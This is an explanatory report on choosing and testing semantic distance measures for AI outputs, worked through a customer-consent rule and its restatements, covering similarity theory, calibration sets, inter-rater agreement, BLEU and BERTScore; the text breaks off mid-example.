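# Measuring how far an AI system's outputs are from a reference meaning: choosing a semantic distance, testing it and setting a threshold

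## What a semantic distance is

A semantic distance is a number for how far one meaning is from another. People who build or oversee AI systems use such numbers mainly to check output. Someone writes down the answer a system should give, and a program scores how close the system's own answer comes to it. The meaning written down is the reference, and any procedure that returns the number is a measure. Engineers often call a measure a "metric", a word that mathematicians define more strictly.

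The practice is older than today's language models. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) traces it from counts of shared words, such as BLEU, a 2002 measure for machine translation, to numerical representations of texts and, more recently, to language models prompted for a verdict. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) mentions further uses, including plagiarism detection, document search and testing whether a text keeps its meaning after private details are removed. Small differences can matter a great deal in such work. The paper gives the example of a contract clause where replacing "or" with "and" changes the parties' obligations.

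### A rule and three restatements

Suppose a company has the following rule, R, and asks an AI system to restate it for a staff handbook.

> **R.** A customer's records may go to an outside firm only if the customer has agreed in writing.

Three restatements come back.

> **A.** Without the customer's written consent, no outside firm gets their records.
>
> **B.** A customer's records may go to an outside firm even if the customer has not agreed in writing.
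>
> **C.** A customer's records may go to an outside firm only if the customer has agreed.

A is a paraphrase of R. B is worded much like R but has a contrary meaning. C drops a condition, so a spoken yes is enough.

The obvious way to measure distance is to count word changes. Turning R into B takes two changes, replacing "only" with "even" and inserting "not". Turning R into C also takes two, deleting "in" and "writing". Turning R into A takes fifteen, because the sentences share only five words and arrange them differently. We can also compare what each text implies for a company that sends a customer's records to an outside firm.

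| Text | Word changes from R | Customer agreed in writing | Customer agreed by phone only | Customer did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | no breach | breach | breach |
| A | 15 | no breach | breach | breach |
| B | 2 | no breach | no breach | no breach |
| C | 2 | no breach | no breach | breach |

A agrees with R in all three situations, C disagrees with it in one, and B disagrees with it in two. By the word count, B and C are equally far from R, and A is much farther.

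A program that accepts or rejects restatements also needs a cut-off, the distance at which it stops accepting them. It makes a false acceptance when it accepts an output that differs from the reference in a way that matters, as B does. It makes a false rejection when it rejects an output that means the same for the purpose at hand, as A does. With a cut-off of five word changes, the program makes both errors. Raising the cut-off to fifteen makes it accept A, but it still accepts B. No cut-off would make the program accept A and reject B, because B has fewer word changes than A.

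Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity*, judged each candidate cut-off by its true positive rate (the share of pairs labelled similar that the measure passed) and its false positive rate (the share of pairs labelled dissimilar that it passed). The false positive rate is the rate of false acceptance, and 1 minus the true positive rate is the rate of false rejection.

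### What people compare

R and its restatements are all sentences, and most published measures compare one text with another. Someone who writes rules for an AI system often wants to know instead whether a system with R among its instructions acts on it, since a system may recite R perfectly and still release customer files without consent. Answering that question means comparing a sentence with a record of conduct, such as a thousand requests for customer files, with the system's decision on each and the consent on file at the time.

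A semantic distance can also compare interpreters, the people or AI systems that apply a stated rule to cases. Two clerks with the same text of R can disagree about whether ticking a box on a website counts as agreement in writing. Their readings of R are then some distance apart even though the distance between their texts is zero, and only their decisions on cases reveal the difference.

Three technical terms recur in this report. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways get similar vectors. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An LLM judge is a large language model asked to compare an output with a reference and return a verdict or a score.

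### Same topic or same meaning

All four sentences above are about customer records, outside firms and consent, so in that sense B is closely related to R. Theron calls this looser notion semantic relatedness and separates it from semantic similarity, by which he means likeness in meaning. His sample includes the headlines "china stocks close mixed friday" and "chinese stocks close higher midday friday", which share a subject, country and day but count as dissimilar because they report different market movements. Measures can miss this distinction. Oliva and colleagues warn that embeddings may represent two sentences as similar when a single negating word makes them opposites.

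"Same meaning" can be a loose standard. In the strict version, each text entails the other, so neither could be true without the other. Theron reports that Dolan and Brockett had to give up the strict version when they built the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a widely used set of sentence pairs from 2005, because it would have left them with little beyond near-identical strings. Their raters used a looser definition of equivalence and agreed with each other on 84% of pairs. Another standard dataset grades pairs from 0 to 5, and its guidelines allow a 3 where the sentences are roughly equivalent "but some important information differs". Theron counted 3 and above as similar. By that rule, C would probably count as similar to R, because "in writing" is the kind of important information that may differ. A measure can therefore do well on such data and still be too lax for the company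 that wrote R.

### The conditions for a metric

The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the textbook conditions for a distance in order to question them. In Tversky (1977), *Features of Similarity*, a metric δ assigns to every pair of items a number that satisfies

- δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0 (minimality),
- δ(a, b) = δ(b, a) (symmetry),
- δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c) (the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

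Mathematicians usually also require that the distance be zero only for identical items. R and A are different sentences, but a good measure should put them at or near zero, so the items have to be meanings rather than strings of words.

The conditions are easy to meet. The count of word changes meets all of them. Turning R into B takes two changes, as does turning B into R, and turning B into C takes four, the same number as going through R. The count is therefore a metric on sentences, but it ranks the restatements badly. Tversky points out that the conditions are weak, since a rule that gives 0 to identical items and 1 to everything else also satisfies them.

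Symmetry causes a different kind of problem, because one statement can entail another without the reverse being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) treats entailment as a relation between sets, in which one statement entails another if the set of possible situations where the first holds lies inside the set where the second holds. Here, the possible situations are ways of running the company. Every way that complies with R also complies with C, so R entails C. But C does not entail R, because a company that releases records after a phone call complies with C and breaches R.

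The direction of the error matters in practice. If R is the reference and the handbook prints C, staff will send out records they should have kept. If C is the reference and the handbook prints R, staff will hold back some records they could have sent. These errors have different consequences, but a symmetric measure gives both the same number. Some philosophers take the distance between two statements to be the size of their symmetric difference, which is the set of possibilities that belong to one statement and not to the other. For R and C, that set contains the ways of running the company in which records go out on spoken consent alone, and its size is the same whichever statement is the reference. Capturing the direction requires measuring what C allows beyond R separately from what R allows beyond C.

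### How people judge similarity

Human judgements of similarity also have a direction. Tversky gave 69 students twenty-one pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other, and asked whether they preferred the phrasing "a is similar to b" or "b is similar to a". For every pair, most students preferred the phrasing that put the less prominent country first. For example, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. To check whether this was only a habit of speech, Tversky had two further groups of 77 rate how similar the countries were on a 20-point scale, with only the order of the names reversed between the groups. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first (p < .01).

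An experiment with block letters is closer to the case of R and C. Participants saw two letters in very quick succession, one of them a fixed standard, and pressed a key for "same" or "different". They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and in 12.4% when the standard was part of the other letter.

Tversky's explanation treats each item as a set of features. With A and B now standing for the feature sets of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

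S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where f gives the weight of a set of features. Shared features raise the score. Features that only a has lower it at the rate α, and features that only b has lower it at the rate β. People attend more to the item they are asking about, Tversky argues, so α is larger than β. Put in invented numbers: let the features that C and R share weigh 4 and the feature "in writing" weigh 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of C to R is then 4 − 0.2 = 3.8, and the similarity of R to C is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2.

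If the model carries over from countries and letters to sentences, a person who asks how similar an output is to its reference will forgive a missing condition more readily than an added one. For a rule like R, the missing condition is the worse mistake, so the company would want β above α. Tversky was describing how people judge, and a measure doesn't have to copy them. He still thought that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

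Tversky was even more doubtful about the triangle inequality. His 1977 example was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba, and Cuba to Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly similar at all. The example works because the first comparison is based on geography and the second on politics.

### Goodman's objection

Five years earlier, the philosopher Nelson Goodman had used shifts of that kind to attack the idea of similarity. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman (1972) argues that calling two things similar is incomplete until one names the respect in which they are similar. If similarity meant sharing at least one property, everything would be similar to everything, and if it meant sharing all properties, nothing would be similar to anything else. Goodman shows that counting shared properties fails too. If any grouping of things counts as a property, every pair in a universe of n things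 shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so the count cannot rank the pairs. With three things, for example, each pair shares two properties: membership of that pair and membership of the whole.

The remaining option is to weigh properties by importance, which changes with the person and the occasion. In Goodman's example of an airport check-in, a spectator sorts the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passenger by destination and owner. He also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water dyed red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together. Similarly, an editor looking for duplicated sentences would pair R with B, while a privacy officer would pair R with A.

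Goodman also argues that once someone has named the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" is redundant, because "similar in colour" amounts to "of the same colour". Likewise, if the only thing that matters is whether a restatement rules out the same transfers as R, a direct check is enough and a distance adds nothing. A distance is useful when several respects matter and must be weighed against each other, or when directly checking thousands of outputs is impractical. Goodman accepts that psychologists' maps of hues and pitches can serve as a standard measure of similarity under the conditions of the experiments that produced them, but he denies that they settle how alike two things are in general.

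### Miller's weather

An argument by the philosopher David Miller suggests that naming the respects may not be enough to define a semantic distance, because the same facts allow more than one list of respects. The argument comes from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper wanted to hold that science makes progress even though its theories keep turning out false. For that to be true, some false theories must be closer to the truth than others. In 1974, Pavel Tichý proposed measuring this closeness, known as truthlikeness, by counting mistakes about basic traits.

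The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Miller's reply with a toy weather report. There are three basic traits, hot, rainy and windy, and the day has all of them. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" makes one mistake, "cold, dry, windy" makes two and "cold, dry, still" makes three. The encyclopedia then introduces two new words. A day is *minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is therefore hot, minnesotan and arizonan, and anyone can restate the forecasts in the new vocabulary.

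| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The order has reversed, although the facts are the same. There is no logical reason to start from the old words and treat the new ones as artificial compounds, because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan".

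Some defenders of Tichý's approach reply that certain properties really are basic, so "hot" and "rainy" mark real divisions in the world while "minnesotan" does not. But it is hard to know which properties are basic, and nobody can estimate a distance without knowing this.

Tichý denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the old terms, "cold, rainy, windy" is one step from the truth, while its supposed translation into the new terms is three steps away. If the neighbours of a possibility are part of what makes it that possibility, the translation fails. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument*, argues that "minnesotan" is either shorthand for a compound of "hot" and "rainy" or a basic term in its own right. If it is shorthand, one should expand it before counting, and the ranking never reverses. If it is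 basic, no definition connects the two vocabularies, and there is nothing to translate. On Raclavský's account, a distance depends on the theory, the truth and the conceptual system in which one states them, so opposite rankings in different systems do not contradict each other.

In *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský*, Miller had already judged that an earlier version of this case was no real advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a worry about Tichý's response, namely that if the choice of concepts is a matter of taste, two groups of forecasters could respond to the same evidence, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

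That is a serious problem for anyone who believes in scientific progress. A company that checks restatements of a rule can accept it, provided the company writes down its vocabulary, because even ordinary terms can reverse which of two outputs counts as closer to the truth. Suppose a customer agreed in writing and the company sent the records. One AI-written log entry reads "no agreement, records sent" and another reads "no agreement, nothing sent". Scored on agreement and dispatch, the first entry has one mistake and the second has two. An auditor's form might instead ask whether the customer agreed and whether the dispatch matched the agreement, meaning that records went out if and only if the customer had said yes. Since the customer did agree and the dispatch did match, the first entry is now wrong on both points and the second is wrong only on agreement. "Matched" is not a contrived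 term here, because an auditor needs to know whether records were sent only with the customer's agreement and whenever the customer agreed.

Some orders hold however finely the situations are divided. B departs from R in every situation where C does, so dividing the situations into consent by phone, by voicemail or across a counter can change the size of the gap but can't put C further from R than B.

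### Fixing the purpose

The purpose of the comparison determines the respects, their weights, the direction and the vocabulary. A material difference is a difference in meaning that matters for that purpose, which someone must fix before measuring. Suppose the purpose is to ensure that no customer's records leave the company without written consent. Then the missing "in writing" in C is material, and so is every difference in B. R concerns what may happen and A concerns what does happen, a distinction that a lawyer might want to keep in a contract but that can be ignored in a staff handbook. A dropped condition should count for more than an added one. If the purpose is instead to sort documents by subject for the legal department, all four sentences belong in the same group and a measure of relatedness is the right tool.

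An LLM judge's instructions should state the purpose of the comparison. Aksoy and colleagues gave judges several alternative definitions of semantic similarity and found that changing the definition changed the size of the effects they were studying but not the direction. Their judges scored from 0 to 100, and a cut-off of 80 chosen under one definition may pass different outputs under another.

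## Writing the reference and labelling which differences matter

R is a single sentence, but a reference can also be a list of acceptable sentences, a list of separate claims, a rubric or a set of decided cases. The form affects which errors a measure can detect. The table gives R in each form, and the weights in the rubric are invented.

| Form | R in that form |
|---|---|
| One model sentence | A customer's records may go to an outside firm only if the customer has agreed in writing. |
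| Several acceptable sentences | The sentence above, or A, or "Get the customer's written agreement before you send their records to an outside firm." |
| List of claims | (1) A customer's records may go to an outside firm only if that customer has agreed. (2) A customer's agreement to such a transfer must be in writing. |
| Rubric | Rules out transfers without the customer's agreement (5). Requires the agreement to be in writing (5). Adds no exception (5). Is clear to new staff (1). |
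| Decided cases | Customer signed a form: allowed. Customer agreed by phone only: not allowed. Customer did not agree: not allowed. Customer's husband signed: not allowed. |

### What each form catches and misses

One model sentence is enough when every correct output means the same thing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, looked for such questions in two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. They removed the answer options and asked two people whether each question was still specific enough to answer and had only one correct answer. Dropping the questions that failed cut the collections by more than half. The task of restating R passes the same check, since there is only one rule to restate. The question "What should staff do before sending records to an outside firm?" fails it, because "get the customer's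 written consent" and "look for a signed form in the file" are both reasonable answers with different meanings.

When the reference lists several acceptable sentences, a program compares the output with each one and keeps the best score, as *SAGE-QA* (2026) does for reading-comprehension answers. Averaging would be a mistake, because an output identical to one sentence would score lower for differing from the others. The weakness of this form is that the list may omit acceptable sentences. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected answers that did not exactly match any human-written reference, and raters judged 55% of the answer-reference pairs equivalent. Language models are poor at finding missing sentences. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed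 answer lists that lacked two correct members and recovered only 10–15% of the missing members, although they were six to seven times better at spotting wrong ones. Correct outputs that the measure has rejected are a better source of new sentences.

A list of claims makes it possible to see which part of the meaning is missing. Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025), in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, want each claim to state one fact and make sense on its own. Their program pairs the claims in two lists one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and claims left without a partner lower the score. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, give a formula for comparing two such sets:

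score = 2 × (sum of the similarities of the paired items) / (|a| + |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the numbers of items in the two sets. C contains claim 1 and lacks claim 2, so it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. Now take an output that contains both claims and adds "Our suppliers are exempt." It scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8, which is better than C, even though it lets suppliers have records without any consent at all. The harmless addition "Consent forms are at reception" would also give 0.8. Someone therefore has to read the unpaired claims as well as the score. People also split texts differently. When pairs of annotators listed the claims in 120 news comments for Makaiová and colleagues, they found about three per comment on average, and their counts differed by about two.

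A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote one for each patient encounter to grade AI-written medical notes. A rubric can include requirements that the model sentence leaves unstated, such as "adds no exception", but it misses any error that no criterion covers. The total score can also hide a serious failure. C fails one criterion and still earns 11 of 16 points, so it is safer to make the material criteria pass-or-fail and weight only the rest. Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to label borderline outputs. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions and found that the difficult responses were often plausible but left a threshold or a medication limit implicit. For R, a similar output would be "Make sure the customer's consent is on file", which suggests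 written consent without requiring it.

Decided cases can be used to compare what follows from two texts, or to compare a rule with conduct. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, compare database queries this way, counting two as the same if they return the same results. But different rules can give the same result on every case in the set. None of the four cases in the table mentions a supplier, so they cannot reveal the supplier exemption.

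The reference itself may be wrong, whatever its form. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Fox works for an AI evaluation vendor, and the check was stricter than ordinary clinical practice, since a good note can leave things out. Even so, anyone using R as a reference should first confirm that it matches the company's actual policy.

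### Listing the differences in advance

The next step is to list the differences that outputs are likely to show and decide which are material. For the staff handbook, the list might look like this.

| Difference | Example | Material? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the records | "an outside firm abroad" for "an outside firm" | yes |
| Which consent counts | "has not objected" for "has agreed in writing" | yes |
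| Whose consent counts | "the account manager has agreed" | yes |
| Added exception | "except for our suppliers" | yes |
| Added fact that changes no decision | "Consent forms are at reception." | no |
| Tone | "Please remember that..." | no |
| Length | the same rule in three sentences | no |

If the company waits until it has seen the scores to list which differences matter, it will be tempted to excuse whatever its favourite measure missed. A list also gives raters a shared standard. With the 0-to-5 similarity scale described earlier, each rater has to decide which differences are "important" and which are "unimportant". By contrast, *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) instructed its annotators to compare meaning rather than wording and to ignore bracketed details such as names and ages.

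Tone and length belong on the list because they affect judgements even when nobody intends them to. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated pairs of AI responses for overall similarity and then, in a second round, for meaning and form separately. Overall ratings followed meaning most closely, but similar form raised them too. One pair averaged 1.75 out of 5 for meaning, 4.13 for form and 2.50 overall. Ordinary pairs from the least similar quarter of the sample averaged higher for meaning (2.62) but lower overall (2.13). Raters should therefore answer a question about meaning alone.

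### Omission, addition and contradiction

The label "materially different" doesn't record what went wrong. C omits a condition, the supplier exemption adds something, and B contradicts R. These errors need separate labels because they differ in their effects and in how easily a measure detects them.

Bulian and colleagues built the distinction into their rating form. Raters first said whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it was not, they said whether it could replace the first without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Raters who said it could not then answered separate questions about what it removed and added. The form avoided the word "equivalence" because raters might each interpret it differently.

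Their definition is deliberately one-directional, because an addition can improve an answer. One question was which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency. The reference was "HIV/AIDS", and raters approved an answer that also named immunosuppressive medication. Additions to a rule are more often a problem, because a single exception can undo the protection. An omission can make a rule either more permissive or stricter. C is more permissive than R, but leaving out "outside" makes the rule stricter, because it then covers every firm, including the company's own subsidiaries. Raters should therefore also label whether a difference makes the rule more permissive or stricter.

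Omissions are also much harder for current LLM judges to detect. Fox and colleagues gave eight judge designs pairs of medical notes that differed by one error and counted how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where guessing would give 0.5. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had earlier found that language models were poor at detecting missing text in general. If a calibration set pools all errors under one label, a judge could look adequate even though it almost never detects outputs like C.

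### References with several readings

R does not specify whether the customer must have agreed to this particular transfer or whether a general consent signed when opening the account is enough. Saparina and Lapata call a question ambiguous if it has distinct readings that lead to different answers. Their example is a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

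The same test works for rules. The person writing the reference spells out each reading in full and looks for a realistic case where the readings give different results. For R, such a case is a customer who signed a general consent form and has never heard of the firm. If nobody can find such a case, one reference is enough. Whether ticking a box counts as writing is a separate problem about how interpreters apply the rule.

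Several people can find the readings by independently answering the same questions about the rule. Saparina and Lapata point out that multiple valid answers emerge naturally when annotators disagree. Language models can also propose readings, but they tend to propose too many, so a person still has to remove the wrong ones. On ambiguous questions in conversation, a 235-billion-parameter model prompted to list readings and their answers covered 66.2% of the correct answers, and only 49.7% of the answers it gave were correct. A 4-billion-parameter model that Saparina and Lapata trained for the task covered 78.1%, and 53.5% of its answers were correct. On questions with only one reading, only 40.7% of the smaller model's answers were correct.

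If the author of the rule is available, the simplest solution is to ask them what they meant and rewrite R, for example by adding "to that transfer" at the end. The company should keep one reference per reading when nobody has the authority to choose, as with a clause in a signed contract, or when the person making a request could reasonably mean either reading. Saparina and Lapata allow up to five readings and suggest that asking for clarification may be better when there are more.

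How to score the output depends on its task. If it may adopt any reasonable reading, the best match counts. If it should set out all the readings, the relevant quantities are

recall = (sum of the similarities of the paired answers) / (number of reference answers),

precision = (sum of the similarities of the paired answers) / (number of answers in the output).

Saparina and Lapata trained their model for recall on ambiguous questions and for precision on unambiguous ones. If R has two readings, an output that states only one of them has a recall of 1/2. If R has one reading, an output that states it and adds a spurious one has a precision of 1/2. A cautious company could also accept only the stricter reading until someone settles which one is meant.

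### Building the calibration set

A calibration set consists of reference-output pairs that people have labelled as materially different or not. The company uses it to test a measure and to set the cut-off.

Most of the pairs should come from the system's real outputs. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* that sentences paired at random are nearly always unrelated. A measure can score those pairs correctly from the topic alone. Real outputs avoid that problem, but many of them will be easy. Qiu and colleagues drew their 90 pairs from different levels of embedding similarity and edited some to vary the form while keeping the content. Sampling by level ensures that the pairs include the difficult middle range.

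Dangerous outputs may be too rare to appear in such a sample. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with similar wording and opposite meanings made up a tiny share of existing test sets and barely affected the results. The company should write some dangerous outputs by inserting "not", deleting "in writing" or adding an exemption, and then check each one. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The company should also label these planted errors in the data, because their share of the set doesn't show how often the system makes such errors.

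At least two people then label every pair without seeing each other's labels, the measure's scores or the marks on planted errors. Wang and colleagues trained their annotators on examples with known scores and kept those who got at least 75% right. Qiu and colleagues mixed in pairs of identical responses, which annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 judgements, and repeated some pairs later in reverse order. Checks like these are worthwhile because an annotator may misunderstand the task, as Makaiová and colleagues found with one of theirs. Agreement rose once they excluded that person's work.

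The next step is adjudication, which means settling the disagreements. For *PEDANTS* (2024), a study of answer equivalence, two annotators labelled each of 6,626 examples and disagreed on 801 of them, or 12.1%. The researchers reviewed those by hand and picked the better judgement. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) recommends a panel of physicians over a single adjudicator, so that the result depends less on any one person. Some disputes arise because the reference is ambiguous, in which case the company should rewrite it. Other disputes have no good answer. The company can leave those pairs out but should report how many there were, because removing the hardest pairs makes every measure look better than it is. It should also keep the original labels, which it needs to calculate agreement.

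Finally, the company should hold back part of the set while it chooses a measure, rewords a judge's instructions or adjusts the cut-off. Fox and colleagues set aside 151 pairs before they began searching for better prompts, and they kept all pairs from the same consultation on the same side of the split. Likewise, all restatements of the same rule should go on the same side, or the test will partly measure familiarity with that rule. The number of pairs the company needs depends on its risk tolerance.

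### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. p_e is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items the first rater gave that label multiplied by the share the second rater gave it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

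*From Geometric Labels to Semantic Understanding of Indoor Building Components* (2026) gives a real example. Two groups of reviewers decided whether each of 800 machine-written descriptions needed correction. Both groups passed 748 and both flagged 41, while 5 were flagged only by the second group and 6 only by the first. The observed agreement is therefore 789/800, or 0.98625. The first group passed 753 in total and the second 754, so

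p_e = (753/800 × 754/800) + (47/800 × 46/800) ≈ 0.8905,

κ ≈ (0.98625 − 0.8905) / (1 − 0.8905) ≈ 0.874.

Kappa becomes misleading when one label dominates. In a test for the software package *ragR* (2026), one annotator marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 29/30, but chance agreement is also 1 × 29/30, so kappa is 0. Saparina and Lapata had the same problem when three annotators checked whether each reading fitted its answer. All three agreed on 81% of pairs in one dataset and 84% in the other. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.30 and 0.27, because over 90% of the judgements were positive. Planting errors in the calibration set helps with this too, because it makes the labels more balanced.

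Raw agreement alone can mislead in the other direction, because some of it can occur by chance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which splitting a grading task into yes-or-no questions raised agreement among twelve LLM judges by 0.45. According to the review, this figure is not corrected for chance. It is best to report raw agreement, kappa and how often each label occurs. Weighted kappa, which counts some disagreements as worse than others, suits a set where mistaking B for a paraphrase is much worse than confusing an addition with an omission.

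### How closely people agree about meaning

People agree fairly well when they rate short answers to specific questions. In the study by Bulian and colleagues, two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair matched 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also handles graded scales and larger groups of raters, was 0.84. *PEDANTS* reports an alpha of 0.75.

Agreement is much lower for longer and more open-ended texts. Raters in the study by Qiu and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.606 on similarity of form but only 0.329 on similarity of meaning. Their meaning ratings were within one point of each other in 81.5% of comparisons, but the scale had only five points. Raters who saw a pair again gave it the same meaning score in 19 of 24 cases, so the disagreement seems to come from stable differences in their standards rather than from carelessness.

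This kind of disagreement limits how precisely anyone can validate a measure. If two people agree on 92% of pairs, and two measures match the first person's labels on 93% and 91% of them, the measures' ranking might reverse with the second person's labels. Chandak and colleagues judged automatic graders against the level of agreement between two human graders. An automatic grader can exceed that level when compared with a majority label, which is more stable than one person's. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 77.6% of responses (κ = 0.63), while an LLM judge agreed with the majority on 82.9% after the researchers removed ties.

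Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues note that five ratings of 3 have the same average as one rating of 1 and four of 3.5. They chose 14,951 Chinese sentence pairs, partly for ambiguity, and 40.5% of the pairs had ratings with a standard deviation above 0.5 on the 0-to-5 scale. Defining the task better may reduce disagreement. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models grading the importance of medical details agreed with a kappa of only 0.177 without written criteria. With written criteria, two models reached 0.662, but the models and details also differed, so the criteria may not account for the whole gain.

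Asking for a verdict instead of a score can also help, because people who disagree about how far apart two sentences are may still agree on whether they are roughly equivalent. Wang and colleagues had 15 language researchers compare "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" with "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe". The scores ranged from 0 to 3.5, which makes them a poor target for a measure that claims to be accurate to half a point, but 13 of the 15 were below 3, the score for rough equivalence.

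## Comparing texts by word overlap and embeddings

Once the company has labelled pairs, it can start testing measures. Those that need the least computation count the words that an output shares with the reference, or compare embeddings of the two texts.

### Counting shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words. R has 17 words, so it contains 17 one-word n-grams, 16 two-word n-grams and so on. An overlap measure counts how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference. As with lists of readings, precision is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output.

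| Text | One-word precision | One-word recall | Two-word precision | Two-word recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/17 = 0.29 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1/16 = 0.06 | 0 |
| B | 16/18 = 0.89 | 16/17 = 0.94 | 13/17 = 0.76 | 13/16 = 0.81 | 0.67 |
| C | 15/15 = 1 | 15/17 = 0.88 | 14/14 = 1 | 14/16 = 0.88 | 0.88 |

BLEU combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Each n-gram in the reference can count as a match only once, so an output gains nothing by repeating a word. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since the single word "customer" has a precision of 1. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty, which multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c) when the output's word count, c, is smaller than the reference's, r.

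For B, the four precisions are 16/18, 13/17, 10/16 and 7/15, and their geometric mean is 0.67. Every sequence in C occurs in R, so C is penalized only for being shorter than R, and its score is e^(1 − 17/15), or 0.88. A has no three-word sequence in common with R, which makes the product of its precisions, and therefore its score, zero. BLEU normally pools the counts from a whole test set, where a zero is unlikely, and a smoothed version exists for single sentences. Smoothing would raise A's score slightly, but it would still be far below B's.

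*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with less overlap. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". So does METEOR, an overlap measure that also accepts shared word stems and synonyms from a lexicon. When a measure matches short word sequences, swapping long clauses barely changes the score, so "X because Y" and "Y because X" get similar scores. Swapping the two clauses of R around "only if" would also have little effect on the score, although the new sentence would no longer restrict transfers.

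### Matching words by their embeddings

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to give credit for different words with similar meanings. A language model first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each one. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. The program then compares tokens by cosine similarity,

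cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |u| is the length of u. It looks up the most similar output token for each reference token, and the average of those cosines is the recall. Doing the same in the other direction gives the precision:

recall = (1/m) × sum over reference tokens x of the highest cos(x, y) for any output token y,

precision = (1/n) × sum over output tokens y of the highest cos(x, y) for any reference token x,

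F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where m and n are the numbers of tokens in the reference and the output. Several tokens may share the same partner.

This example uses "agreed in writing" as a miniature version of the reference R. The outputs "written consent", "not agreed in writing" and "agreed" stand in for A, B and C. To keep the sums short, the example leaves out the word "in" and gives each word one fixed vector. The vectors are invented and all have length 1, so the cosine is u · v.

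| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| agreed | (1, 0, 0) |
| writing | (0, 1, 0) |
| written | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| consent | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| not | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

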